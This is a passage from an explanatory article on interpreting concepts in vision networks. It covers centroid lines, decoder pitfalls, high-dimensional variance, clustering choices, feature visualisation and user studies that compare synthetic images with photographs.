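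Bender and colleagues stop each walk at the largest or smallest value found in real validation images. This limits how far the walk can go but doesn't keep it out of gaps. With the 100 striped patches, the rule would allow every position in the empty stretch.

### Walks through medical images

Medical images show how much the decoder can affect the result. In *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) used 29,468 images in eight diagnostic categories to look for directions that change a skin-lesion classifier's diagnosis. For each training image, a diffusion model used the classifier's gradients to draw *counterfactuals*, which are altered versions that the classifier assigns to other categories.

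They used the diffusion model's encoder to turn each original and its counterfactual into vectors of 4,096 numbers, then subtracted one vector from the other. For each target diagnosis, they grouped the differences with k-means, much as Cornet and colleagues clustered differences between random pairs. The average of each group became a concept direction. They then added a multiple of this direction to a new image's vector and decoded the result, which produced, for example, a purplish core or blue-grey dots.

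For the six directions Varshney and colleagues report, the altered image raised the classifier's probability for the target diagnosis in 70% to 85% of test cases. Any increase, however small, counted as a success. Larger steps usually succeeded more often but gave less realistic images. Many directions also added pink or violet tones, regardless of the diagnosis. These tones could be real signs of disease, colour associations in the classifier or a tendency of the diffusion model, and the researchers don't treat colour changes alone as concepts.

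Their method also used fewer resources than the group's earlier one, which kept the intermediate images and searched one latent dimension at a time. For melanoma, storage fell from 314 to 69 megabytes, and finding the directions took about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor instead of 80 minutes on a graphics processor. But generating the counterfactuals took more than 40 hours with either method, so the total running time hardly changed.

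A decoder can also fail to show a change that the direction does represent. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each chest X-ray into a latent vector and reconstructs the X-ray from it. They computed each concept vector with Kim's method from 250 X-rays with a condition and 250 without it, then averaged several such vectors. They added the average to an X-ray's latent vector, or subtracted it, and decoded the result. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the decoder did show the change, with the heart growing when they added the average and shrinking when they subtracted it.

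The success score measures how much the area that changed overlaps with the marked location of the condition, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). The table compares the paper's averaged vectors from one dataset with Latent Shift, an older method that follows a classifier's gradient.

| Condition | Concept vector | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
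| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The concept vector did better only for cardiomegaly. For small conditions, the picture often didn't change meaningfully. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reconstructs small details poorly, and that a single direction can't represent something that appears in different parts of the lung. An unchanged picture is therefore weak evidence that a concept doesn't vary along a line.

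### Re-encoding the generated image

A generator can also draw a realistic image for an empty point, which is a more serious failure for anyone studying a concept's extent. It is trained to make realistic images, and nothing in that training teaches it to leave such a point blank. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes a decoder for DINOv2 as "making any point in this space visually decodable". At position 4.5 in the striped-patch example, such a decoder might draw stripes of medium width, and a viewer would conclude that the concept covers them.

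Even when intermediate images exist, a straight line may not pass through their activations. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted text-to-image models for intermediate attributes and found that the activations rarely fell on the line between the extremes.

The investigator can test a generated image by passing it back through the classifier and measuring how far its activation vector lands from the requested point. In the six-member example, suppose the requested point is (3.9, 5.2, 0), at position 1.5, and the generated image re-encodes to (3.6, 4.8, 2). The image is at position 1, which is 0.5 short, but it is also 2 units off the line, so its total distance from the requested point is about 2.1. Members E and F are each 0.5 from that point, so either would represent it better.

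Bender and colleagues use a weaker form of this check when they rank directions by their effect on a classifier. They count an edit only if the classifier's decision changes and re-encoding shows that the component moved in the requested direction. An edit can pass this test even if the component moves much less than requested or the representation also moves in other directions.

Realistic pictures often misrepresent the activations they were made from. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained diffusion decoders on either the grid of activation vectors that a classifier computes across an image or the average of those vectors. Pictures made from averages were about as realistic as those the same diffusion model made from class names. But the classifier's top class for the original image was among its top five classes for only 42% to 47% of these pictures, compared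 with 87% to 95% of those made from full grids. The classifiers predict the class from the average, so a faithful picture should have preserved the original's class.

Neukirch and colleagues also mixed the grids of two photographs in different proportions and generated an image from each mix. When they re-encoded the images, the match to the mixed grid was usually worst for an equal mix, which suggests that an average of two real representations may not correspond to a natural image. The centroid at position 0 is an average of many representations, so even its picture needs checking.

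Retrieving a real photograph can come closer to the requested point than generating an image with a trained decoder. Shirahama and colleagues tested the decoder of Bordes and colleagues on 200 photographs, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The generated images had a mean squared distance of 277 from their targets, compared with 71 for the nearest other real photograph. Bordes and colleagues reported good matches using a different measure, whether the original was the real image nearest to the generated one, which can be true even when the two are far apart. Their results were also clearly worse for a network trained with class labels, as this ResNet-50 was.

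Shirahama and colleagues reduced the distance to 8.6 by re-encoding the image during generation. At every step, their method estimates the finished image, passes it through the classifier and adjusts the diffusion model to bring the result closer to the target. Each image takes about two and a half hours to generate.

Because this decoder is so accurate, a large distance between a target vector and the vector of the decoded image can indicate that no real images lie near the target. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so Shirahama and colleagues used caption vectors as targets, after shrinking them to the usual length of image vectors. The mean squared distance was 2.5, compared with 0.06 for targets from real photographs in a repeat run. The decoder still produced reasonable pictures when they stretched or shrank a photograph's vector by 20%, so unfamiliar vectors alone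 did not make it fail. They concluded that no real images lie near the captions. On a centroid line, an investigator can similarly compare the distances at sampled positions with those for the members' own vectors. A sharp rise between two groups of members would suggest a gap.

An image whose representation lands close to the target point doesn't prove that real images occupy that point. Some of Shirahama and colleagues' images landed very close to their targets but showed a wolf with impossible anatomy or an unrecognisable grey fox. The risk of such images is greatest when the decoder optimises the same distance that the investigator uses as a check. A second network can provide some independent evidence. When Neukirch and colleagues generated images from the activations of one classifier, ConvNeXt, and ran them through a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50's top five predictions included its original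 prediction 92% of the time. This test can confirm what an image shows, but not its position on the line, which is defined only in the first network's representation space.

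## How much of a concept can one line show?

In the six-member example, one line kept 36% of the variance and another kept 64%, but each vector had only three numbers. Vectors in vision networks commonly have 768 or more, and a single line then usually keeps much less of the variance.

### One line in 768 dimensions

Suppose the members of a cluster spread equally in all 768 dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. The variance along any line is σ², and the total variance is 768σ². A line through the centroid therefore keeps 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%, whatever its direction.

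The total variance is also the average squared distance from the centroid, so a typical member is √768 σ, or about 27.7σ, from the centroid. If the members follow a normal distribution, nearly all of them are about that far away, because the standard deviation of the distances is only 0.7σ. Their positions on the line mostly fall between −2σ and 2σ. The trajectory therefore covers a short stretch in the middle of the cluster, with no members nearby.

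Two members with the same position on the line are typically 39.17σ apart, which is barely closer than the 39.19σ typical of two members picked at random. Neighbouring images in a trajectory can therefore differ in almost every way that the cluster allows.

This also affects how well the investigator can retrieve images by their full distance from a point on the line. The square of that distance is (*t* − *s*)² + *r*². Between members, *r*² varies by about 39σ², while a separation of 2σ along the line adds only 4σ². So the search mostly finds members with small residual distances and may return the same few at many positions. Measuring distance along only the first few principal components reduces the problem.

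Real activation vectors are less regular than this. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, rescaled CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs so that every direction had a variance of 1. The vectors' average distance from their mean was 27.43, close to the predicted 27.7, as the rescaling almost guarantees. But the distances varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 3.92, about six times that of normally distributed data rescaled the same way.

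### Why real clusters do better

Without rescaling, the variance is spread very unevenly across directions, and a well-chosen line keeps more than 0.13% of it. Ahnouch and Elaachak calculated the effective rank of each network's vectors, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. Out of 768 directions, it was 95 for CLIP and 205 for DINOv2. The 95 leading directions in CLIP carried 66% of the variance, or about 0.7% each on average, and the 205 in DINOv2 carried 69%, or about 0.3% each. *RePack then Refine* (2025) describes a similar pattern in patch vectors of 768 numbers, where the variance drops sharply and each direction after the 32nd adds little.

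The first principal component keeps more than the average leading direction. The *participation ratio* gives limits on how much. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

*P* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio *P* equals *n* when *n* directions share the variance equally and the others have none. In general, the first component accounts for at least 1/*P* and at most 1/√*P* of the variance. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 87.9 for the largest version of DINOv2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best single line through the mean of the photographs' representations therefore accounts for between 1.1% and 10.7% of their variance.

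These figures come from mixed collections, and a cluster of similar images can vary in fewer ways. For photographs of house numbers, Ahnouch and Elaachak found an effective rank of 9 out of a possible 512 in a smaller CLIP model. If nine directions shared all the variance equally, each would account for 11% of it.

The share of variance a line keeps is easier to interpret when compared with the average share for a random line, which is 1/*d* in *d* dimensions, and the share of the first principal component, which no line can exceed. For example, a line might keep 2% of the variance, compared with 0.13% for an average random line and 6% for the first principal component. The shares of perpendicular lines add up, so an investigator can also report how much the first three or ten principal components keep together.

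The investigator should calculate a direction's share of the variance on members that were not used to choose it. ACE's clusters have 40 segments each, and 40 points vary in at most 39 dimensions around their centroid. Their first principal component therefore keeps at least 1/39 of their variance, or 2.6%, even if the same direction would keep only 0.13% in a much larger sample. Fitting the direction on half the members and measuring its share on the other half avoids this overestimate.

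### The centroid may not resemble any activation

A centroid is an average, so it may lie far from every activation vector the network produces. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) measured how far CLIP's vectors for photographs in COCO, a standard dataset, lie from their overall mean. The average distance was 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and no photograph's vector was near the mean. The centroid of a single cluster may be closer to the vectors of real images, but it can still lie far from all of them.

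Rumbelow (2026) raises this objection to averages in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study of language models. The method groups activations around *exemplars*, which are real activations, and also stores each group's average. Rumbelow compared exemplars with averages on 500 concepts in text. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the group that best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 without it, then tested that group on new texts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

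| Number of groups | Score using the average | Score using the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The averages did better at every resolution, although they may not match anything the model produces. This may be because averaging cancels out the members' individual peculiarities. In a cluster with equal spread in every direction, a new member is typically 27.7σ from the centroid but 39.2σ from any other member. The centroid can therefore be a good reference point for deciding what belongs to a concept, even when it poorly represents what a member looks like.

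Rumbelow's comparison probably understates how well real examples can score, because each exemplar was the first activation to arrive in its group. A more typical member might have scored higher. The result also comes from a language model, and vision networks could differ.

For a centroid line, it makes sense to keep the centroid as the zero point, use real members as the pictures, and report how far the nearest member is from the centroid.

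Generated images need a different remedy, because every point between −2σ and 2σ on the line is nearly as far from the members as the centroid is. The investigator can take a real member *x*, whose position along the line is *t*, and decode *x* + (*s* − *t*)*u* instead of *m* + *s u*. This vector has the chosen position *s* but keeps the member's residual distance. Bender and colleagues' walks similarly start from a real photograph. The new vector may still combine properties that never occur together, so the investigator has to re-encode the image.

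### How clustering choices change the line

Changing *k* can change a cluster's members, which moves its centroid and can also rotate its principal components. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) illustrate this in *Cluster Paths* with a network that classifies cats and dogs. They added a coloured patch to 90% of the training images, red for cats and blue for dogs, and the network learned to rely on the colour. When they randomised the colours, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%.

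Kroeger and Bindschaedler tried several values of *k* when clustering the last layer and kept finding a third group, although there were only two classes. The group had 416 cats and 431 dogs, with patches of many colours. With *k* = 2, k-means would have had to put these images into the red and blue clusters. A line through the red cluster might then have ended in images with purple or brown patches, and an investigator could have concluded that the concept covers them.

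Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the smallest *k* beyond which cluster membership predicts the network's output no better. This is reasonable for explaining predictions, but it can merge groups that look different and lead to the same prediction. To study a concept's extent, the investigator should draw the line for several values of *k* and report which members join or leave.

The distance measure can matter even more. In *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering* (2025), one algorithm sorted CIFAR-10 images into their classes with 26% accuracy using Euclidean distance and 73% using a normalised version. Normalising usually means scaling every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2*c*, where *c* is their cosine similarity, so it depends only on their directions. The size of the effect varies by network. According to *Image Generation Diversity Issues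 and How to Tame Them* (2024), the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance made almost no difference for DINOv2, but data2vec performed poorly with Euclidean distance and better than all the other networks with cosine distance.

Centring, or subtracting the overall mean from every vector, can greatly change cosine similarities, although it has no effect on k-means with Euclidean distance because it moves all the points together. Levi and Gilboa found that the mean of CLIP's image vectors is 0.94 times as long as the typical distance of an image from that mean. Two unrelated photographs would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.47 instead of 0. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the average similarity between k-means centroids of DINOv2 patch vectors was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 afterwards. This is another reason to prefer lines from the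 overall mean to lines from the origin.

K-means results also depend on the starting centres, which are usually random. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) suggests hierarchical clustering as an alternative that gives the same result every time, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of pixels.

Sparse autoencoders are sensitive to the random seed too. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on DINOv2 with four seeds, paired up the concept vectors from different runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The average was about 0.5, lower than for older methods. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed, but the average would also be 0.5 if the vectors in every pair were 60 degrees apart.

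Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between runs when they required each concept vector to be a weighted average of points from the data. Brzozowski and Chung traced this agreement largely to the runs all starting from the same k-means centroids. They measured the distance between concept vectors from pairs of runs on DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits, where 0 means the vectors are identical. The distance was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for the version by Fel and colleagues, and 0.068 for ordinary autoencoders that started from the shared centroids.

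An investigator who reruns k-means should therefore change the starting centres as well. Kroeger and Bindschaedler restart k-means ten times, but people usually keep only the best run, so they don't see how much the others differ. Comparing the runs shows which clusters contain the same images each time and whether the images on a line stay in the same order. The order can change even if the clusters barely do, because when the first two principal components have almost equal variances, removing a few images from a cluster can rotate the first component by a large angle.

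### Correlated attributes

Some lines mix two properties because those properties often occur in the same images. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. The concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. When the researchers added the "necktie" vector to a portrait's representation and decoded the result, the person gained a tie but also a moustache and eyeglasses.

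This can happen even if the network represents the two properties separately. Suppose a tie adds the vector *a* to an activation, a beard adds *b*, at right angles to *a*, and 60% of people with ties have beards, compared with 20% of people without ties. Subtracting the average activation for people without ties from the average for people with ties gives *a* + 0.4*b*. Moving along a line in this direction increases both the tie and beard components.

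Principal components mix correlated properties even more readily. Suppose ties and beards each contribute a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ. The variance is then 1 + ρ along the direction in which both increase and 1 − ρ along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases. The first variance is larger for any positive ρ, so a principal component would combine ties and beards equally, and the investigator might name it "formal men".

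Erogullari and colleagues address this problem by fitting all the concept vectors together, with a penalty for any that are not at right angles. Judging by the examples they looked at, the new "necktie" vector added a tie while changing the face much less. In a controlled test, they added timestamps to 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others. White boxes appeared more often in pictures with timestamps. A network trained on these pictures used the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Removing the original timestamp vector from its activations helped a little, but made the network much less accurate on clean pictures. Removing the new vector worked well on both clean and timestamped pictures.

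If the penalty is too strong, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer separate images with a property from images without it. Moderate penalties avoided this on average, although some attributes, such as "young", became harder to separate. Right angles may also be the wrong goal. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so it may be appropriate for a network to represent them in similar ways.

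Another remedy is to balance the images before calculating a direction. If beards are equally common among people with and without ties, the difference between the averages is *a*. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes balancing CelebA so that smiling is equally common among images with and without each of the other attributes, and also balancing by gender. Balancing requires labels and enough images of unusual combinations, such as women with neckties. If a cluster has no labels, the investigator can at least look for clean-shaven men in ties and see where they fall on the line.

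### Smooth series and separate groups

A trajectory tends to look smooth because the investigator has sorted the images by position, even if the concept doesn't vary continuously. For example, a cluster might contain two equally large groups whose centres are 10σ apart, where each group has a standard deviation of σ in each of 768 dimensions. The groups don't overlap, but when they are projected onto a random line, their centres are typically only about 0.36σ apart. A histogram of the positions would show two peaks only if the centres were more than 2σ apart, so the investigator would see one continuous series.

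The first principal component would show the gap, because the variance along the line between the two centres is 26σ². A small group is harder to detect. If one group had only 5% of the members, the variance along that line would be 5.75σ², and several other directions in a real cluster could easily have more.

Vision networks do split concepts in this way. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, calculated a separate concept vector for each image instead of one for the whole dataset. Across six networks, they found that concepts often divide into groups, such as nearby and distant cars, and that different concepts can overlap, as cars, buses and trucks did in one layer of the object detector DETR. Even when fitted to only 50 to 100 images, a single vector averaged out the smaller groups.

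Generated images can make a series look even more continuous. Levi and Gilboa describe a method that moves gradually between the CLIP representations of two images and generates an image at each step. The results look appealing, but they often show a different individual at each step rather than the same one changing. In the 2019 CelebA study, faces changed gradually along directions calculated from yes-or-no labels. The study argues that most of the labelled attributes are continuous. This is plausible for smiling, but the pictures don't prove the general claim, because a generator usually changes its output gradually anyway.

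To look for separate groups, the investigator can cluster the members again and colour each image in the trajectory by its new group. If the colours are thoroughly mixed along the line, the groups are split in directions that the line doesn't show. It also helps to check whether neighbours in the trajectory are close in the full representation space.

### The last member is not a boundary

The image at the end of a line is only the most extreme one in the collection along that line, so collecting more images pushes the end outwards even though the concept stays the same. If positions follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 will be about 2.5σ from the centroid on average, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9σ. The last image also need not be unusual overall, because its distance from the centroid across all dimensions can be typical.

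A formula for where membership should stop can also be badly wrong. Ahnouch and Elaachak used the normal distribution to calculate a distance that only 1% of images should exceed, but 31% of the photographs exceeded it. When they set the limit from measured distances instead, the figure fell to 1.0%. Even so, a limit set this way may not keep out unfamiliar images. In one test with a similar limit, 39% of the images from other datasets fell inside it.

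A line that captures a large share of the variance may also be the wrong place to look for a boundary. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested how well distance from the mean of the COCO photographs distinguished new COCO photographs from images in five other datasets. In DINOv2, distance along the leading directions gave an AUROC of 0.167, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the outside images were closer to the mean along those directions. The remaining, low-variance directions gave 0.973. In CLIP, the scores were 0.414 for the leading directions and 0.896 for the rest. When CIFAR-100 was the reference dataset, CLIP's leading directions scored 0.801, still lower than the 0.949 for the low-variance directions.

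The investigator therefore needs images from outside the cluster to find where membership ends. For stripes, these might include checks, dots and plain cloth. Some may have the same positions on the line as striped images and differ only in their residual distances.

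## What do activation maximisation and feature visualisation show?

Unlike the methods discussed so far, *activation maximisation* doesn't need a collection of photographs or a generator trained on one. It starts with random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit or direction in the network responds strongly. It is the main technique in *feature visualisation*, the family of methods that optimise images to show what a part of a network responds to. The resulting image shows something close to a concept's strongest case, but much less about the ordinary and borderline cases that make up most of what the concept covers.

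### Following the gradient

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Fill an image *I* with random noise.
2. Pass it through the network to get its activation vector *h*(*I*), and calculate the response. For a single unit, the response is one entry of *h*(*I*). For a concept vector *w*, it is *w · h*(*I*).
3. Calculate how fast the response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change form the gradient.
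4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response, then return to step 2.

Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the network's weights. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

In an invented example, an image has four pixels in a row, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a unit detects stripes. The unit's response is *r* = *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ − *p*₄, or 0 if that sum is negative. If the starting noise is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), *r* is 0.2. The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), so a step of 0.1 along it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4) and raises *r* to 0.6. After five steps, if we keep the pixels between 0 and 1, the image is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is perfect black and white stripes, and *r* is 2, higher than for any other image.

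The investigator also has to choose which response to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly used *channels*. A convolutional network computes an activation vector at many positions across the image, and a channel is the same entry of that vector at every position. For a class such as "zebra", the paper preferred to maximise the network's raw score for the class rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

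### What the restraints prevent

In a real network, the four steps alone usually produce noise and very fine patterns that the network responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in small ways that change a network's output. Layers that skip or pool positions seem to be part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

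Most methods therefore restrain the image. A typical objective is to maximise the average, over small random transformations *τ*, of

*w · h*(*τ*(*I*)) − *λR*(*I*),

where *R* is a penalty on unnatural images and *λ* sets its strength.

One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses fine noise but also genuine edges. In the four-pixel example, the full stripes have a total variation of 3. With *λ* = 0.6 and no transformations, they score 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which fades from white to black, has a response of 1 and a total variation of 1, so it scores 0.4. The penalised method would rank the fade above the stripes, although the unit detects stripes.

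The random transformations rule out patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

A frequency-based parameterisation treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that form large shapes to narrow ones that form fine texture. The algorithm adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, with the frequencies scaled to have equal energy. It also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. These changes make fine patterns less likely to dominate and let the image develop faster. It can still produce any image, and Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different results.

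A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. The resulting images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### Making an image of a cluster

To visualise a cluster, the investigator can maximise the dot product of *h*(*I*) with either the centroid or the unit vector *u* that points towards it. A dot product increases with the length of *h*(*I*), even if much of that length lies in other directions. In the earlier six-member example, the centroid was (3, 4, 0) and *u* was (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product with *u* would be 10 for an image with the activation vector (6, 8, 0) and 15 for one with (9, 12, 36), although most of the second vector is at right angles to *u*.

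Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity. Multiplying by the cosine once leaves the first image's score at 10 but lowers the second's to about 5.8.

This objective still favours long vectors, since (6, 8, 0) scores higher than the centroid, which scores 5. *Feature inversion* is the search for an image that reproduces a given activation vector. Its strictest form minimises |*h*(*I*) − *m*|², so an image can't improve its score by overshooting the centroid *m*. Carter and colleagues also call their cosine objective feature inversion.

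Their atlas was one of three early methods for making images of averaged activations, along with *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) and *The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021). The three methods differ mainly in how they group activation vectors and what they average.

| Method | How it forms groups | Target for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Flattens the vectors onto a two-dimensional map and divides the map into grid cells | Plain average of each cell |
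| Rathore and colleagues | Clusters the vectors in the original space, within overlapping ranges of length | Plain average of each cluster |
| Stergiou | Flattens the vectors onto a two-dimensional map and runs k-means there | Weighted average of the ten members nearest each centre |

Carter and colleagues passed a million photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet, took one activation vector from a random position in each, and flattened the vectors into a map. Neighbouring cells often changed in an orderly way. One path ran from water to beach to rocky cliffs, and another from few fruits to many. These paths look like trajectories on a centroid line, but Carter and colleagues drew them on the flattened map and did not know how the paths ran through the original space.

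The atlas did lead to testable predictions. One averaged image suggested that the network used the same feature for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, switched about two in five photographs to the intended class. Images of averages can therefore reveal real properties of a network, even if no photograph resembles them.

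Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and other clustering algorithms. In a subjective comparison, they judged the images of the centroids worse and harder to interpret than those of their grid cells.

Rathore and colleagues avoided averaging on a flattened map because flattening can put unrelated vectors next to each other. They clustered vectors from 300,000 images and linked clusters that shared members. One cluster of 398 vectors contained both birds and dogs, and its image seemed to combine the left side of a bird's face with the right side of a dog's. The links showed that this cluster joined a branch of mostly birds to a branch of mostly mammals. Without the links, an investigator might have mistaken the hybrid for a typical member.

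Stergiou tried to stay closer to real members by giving more weight to those near the centre. The weight is proportional to *e* to the power 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance from the centre on the flattened map. A member at distance 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one at 0.5. If the map were ten times larger, the distances would be 2 and 5, and the first member would count only 1.35 times as much. The target can therefore be close to a single member or to a plain average, depending on the map's scale. The optimisation starts from the weighted average of the ten photographs instead of noise, and its objective combines a dot product with a distance to the target. Stergiou presents example images as evidence but does not test whether they help people understand a cluster.

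### Why the image shows a peak

Maximising the response to *u* pushes an image as far along the centroid line as the restraints allow, which can be well beyond the last member. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives a recent example. TRIBE v2 predicts human brain activity from a video network's activations. Bladon and Bent optimised still images to raise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, one of which responds mainly to faces.

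The image generated for the face region had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph. The comparison used only one photograph, so the exact ratio means little. All five runs produced eyes, noses or other facial features, so the images did show that the region responds to faces. But an image with a much higher response than an ordinary face is a poor guide to what ordinary faces look like. For a region that responds to places, the method produced parallel lines that didn't look like any place.

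Even if we find the image that activates a unit most, we still don't know how the unit responds to most other images. In the four-pixel example, pale stripes such as (0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6) give *r* = 0.6. A second unit could stay at 0 until *r* reaches 1, then rise twice as fast. Both units would range from 0 to 2 and respond most to (1, 0, 1, 0), so we couldn't distinguish them by their maximised images, even though only the first responds to pale stripes.

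Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Knowing which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, doesn't guarantee that someone can tell whether another image's response is closer to the highest or the lowest. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions, such as convex ones. A trained network may behave more regularly than the worst case in the proof, so visualisations could still help in practice, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

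A restrained image may not reach the peak. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested 90 inner units of a ResNet-50 classifier, comparing images from two established methods with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The methods' images usually produced weaker responses, with AUROC scores of 0.31 and 0.26, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In a separate ResNet-50 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, however, visualisations produced much stronger responses than natural images. An investigator should therefore report an optimised image's position on the line alongside those of the members.

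### Several images or a lower target

A *diversity term* makes the algorithm produce several different images for the same unit. The images develop together, and the objective subtracts a penalty for similarity between them. Olah and colleagues measured similarity with a table for each image that records how strongly every pair of channels responds at the same positions. If the images are *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on, and *G*ₐ is the table for image *Iₐ*, the objective is

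Σₐ *w · h*(*Iₐ*) − *μ* Σₐ≠ᵦ cos(*G*ₐ, *G*ᵦ),

where *μ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Generating several images with a diversity term can correct a name that is too narrow. For one unit, ordinary optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit's images included cats, foxes and cars, a mix that a single image would probably not have shown.

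The penalty can also create differences that the concept doesn't have. Olah and colleagues found that it sometimes added unrelated details, such as eyes, and that it blended different kinds of ball instead of showing each separately. They suggest that clustering real images can separate the kinds more naturally, and describe an earlier method that clustered a network's activations and optimised one image for each centroid. Even with the penalty, every image is near a peak in activation. The investigator also chooses the number of images, so four images don't mean that a concept has four varieties.

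The investigator can look for weaker cases by minimising (*u · h*(*I*) − *c*)², where *c* is an intermediate response. Many more images produce an intermediate response than the maximum, so the result depends heavily on where the optimisation starts. With a target of 0.6 in the four-pixel example, the pale stripes qualify, but so does (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5), which has one sharp edge and no regular stripes. The original noise reaches the target after a single step.

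Feature inversion leaves fewer possible images because it specifies the whole activation vector. The investigator can use several points on the centroid line, *m* + *s u*, as targets to produce a sequence of synthetic images. This sequence has the same weakness as one from a generative decoder, since a target may be in a region without real images.

### Do the images help people predict a network?

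The best early evidence comes from experiments in which people predicted a unit's response. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

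In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results. Experts did no better than other participants, and people were only slightly more accurate on units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to predict how a network treats natural images. Asking which photographs a concept covers has the same purpose.

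Supporters of synthetic images also argued that optimisation could isolate what activates a unit. In photographs, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so it can be hard to tell which of them the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument by covering part of a photograph with a plain square. They made two versions, one with the square where it reduced the unit's response most and one with it where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more strongly. There were 50 online participants for each kind of reference image.

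| Experiment | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, nine strong and nine weak examples | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one strong example | – | About 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered photographs | 60% | About 67% | 66–67% |

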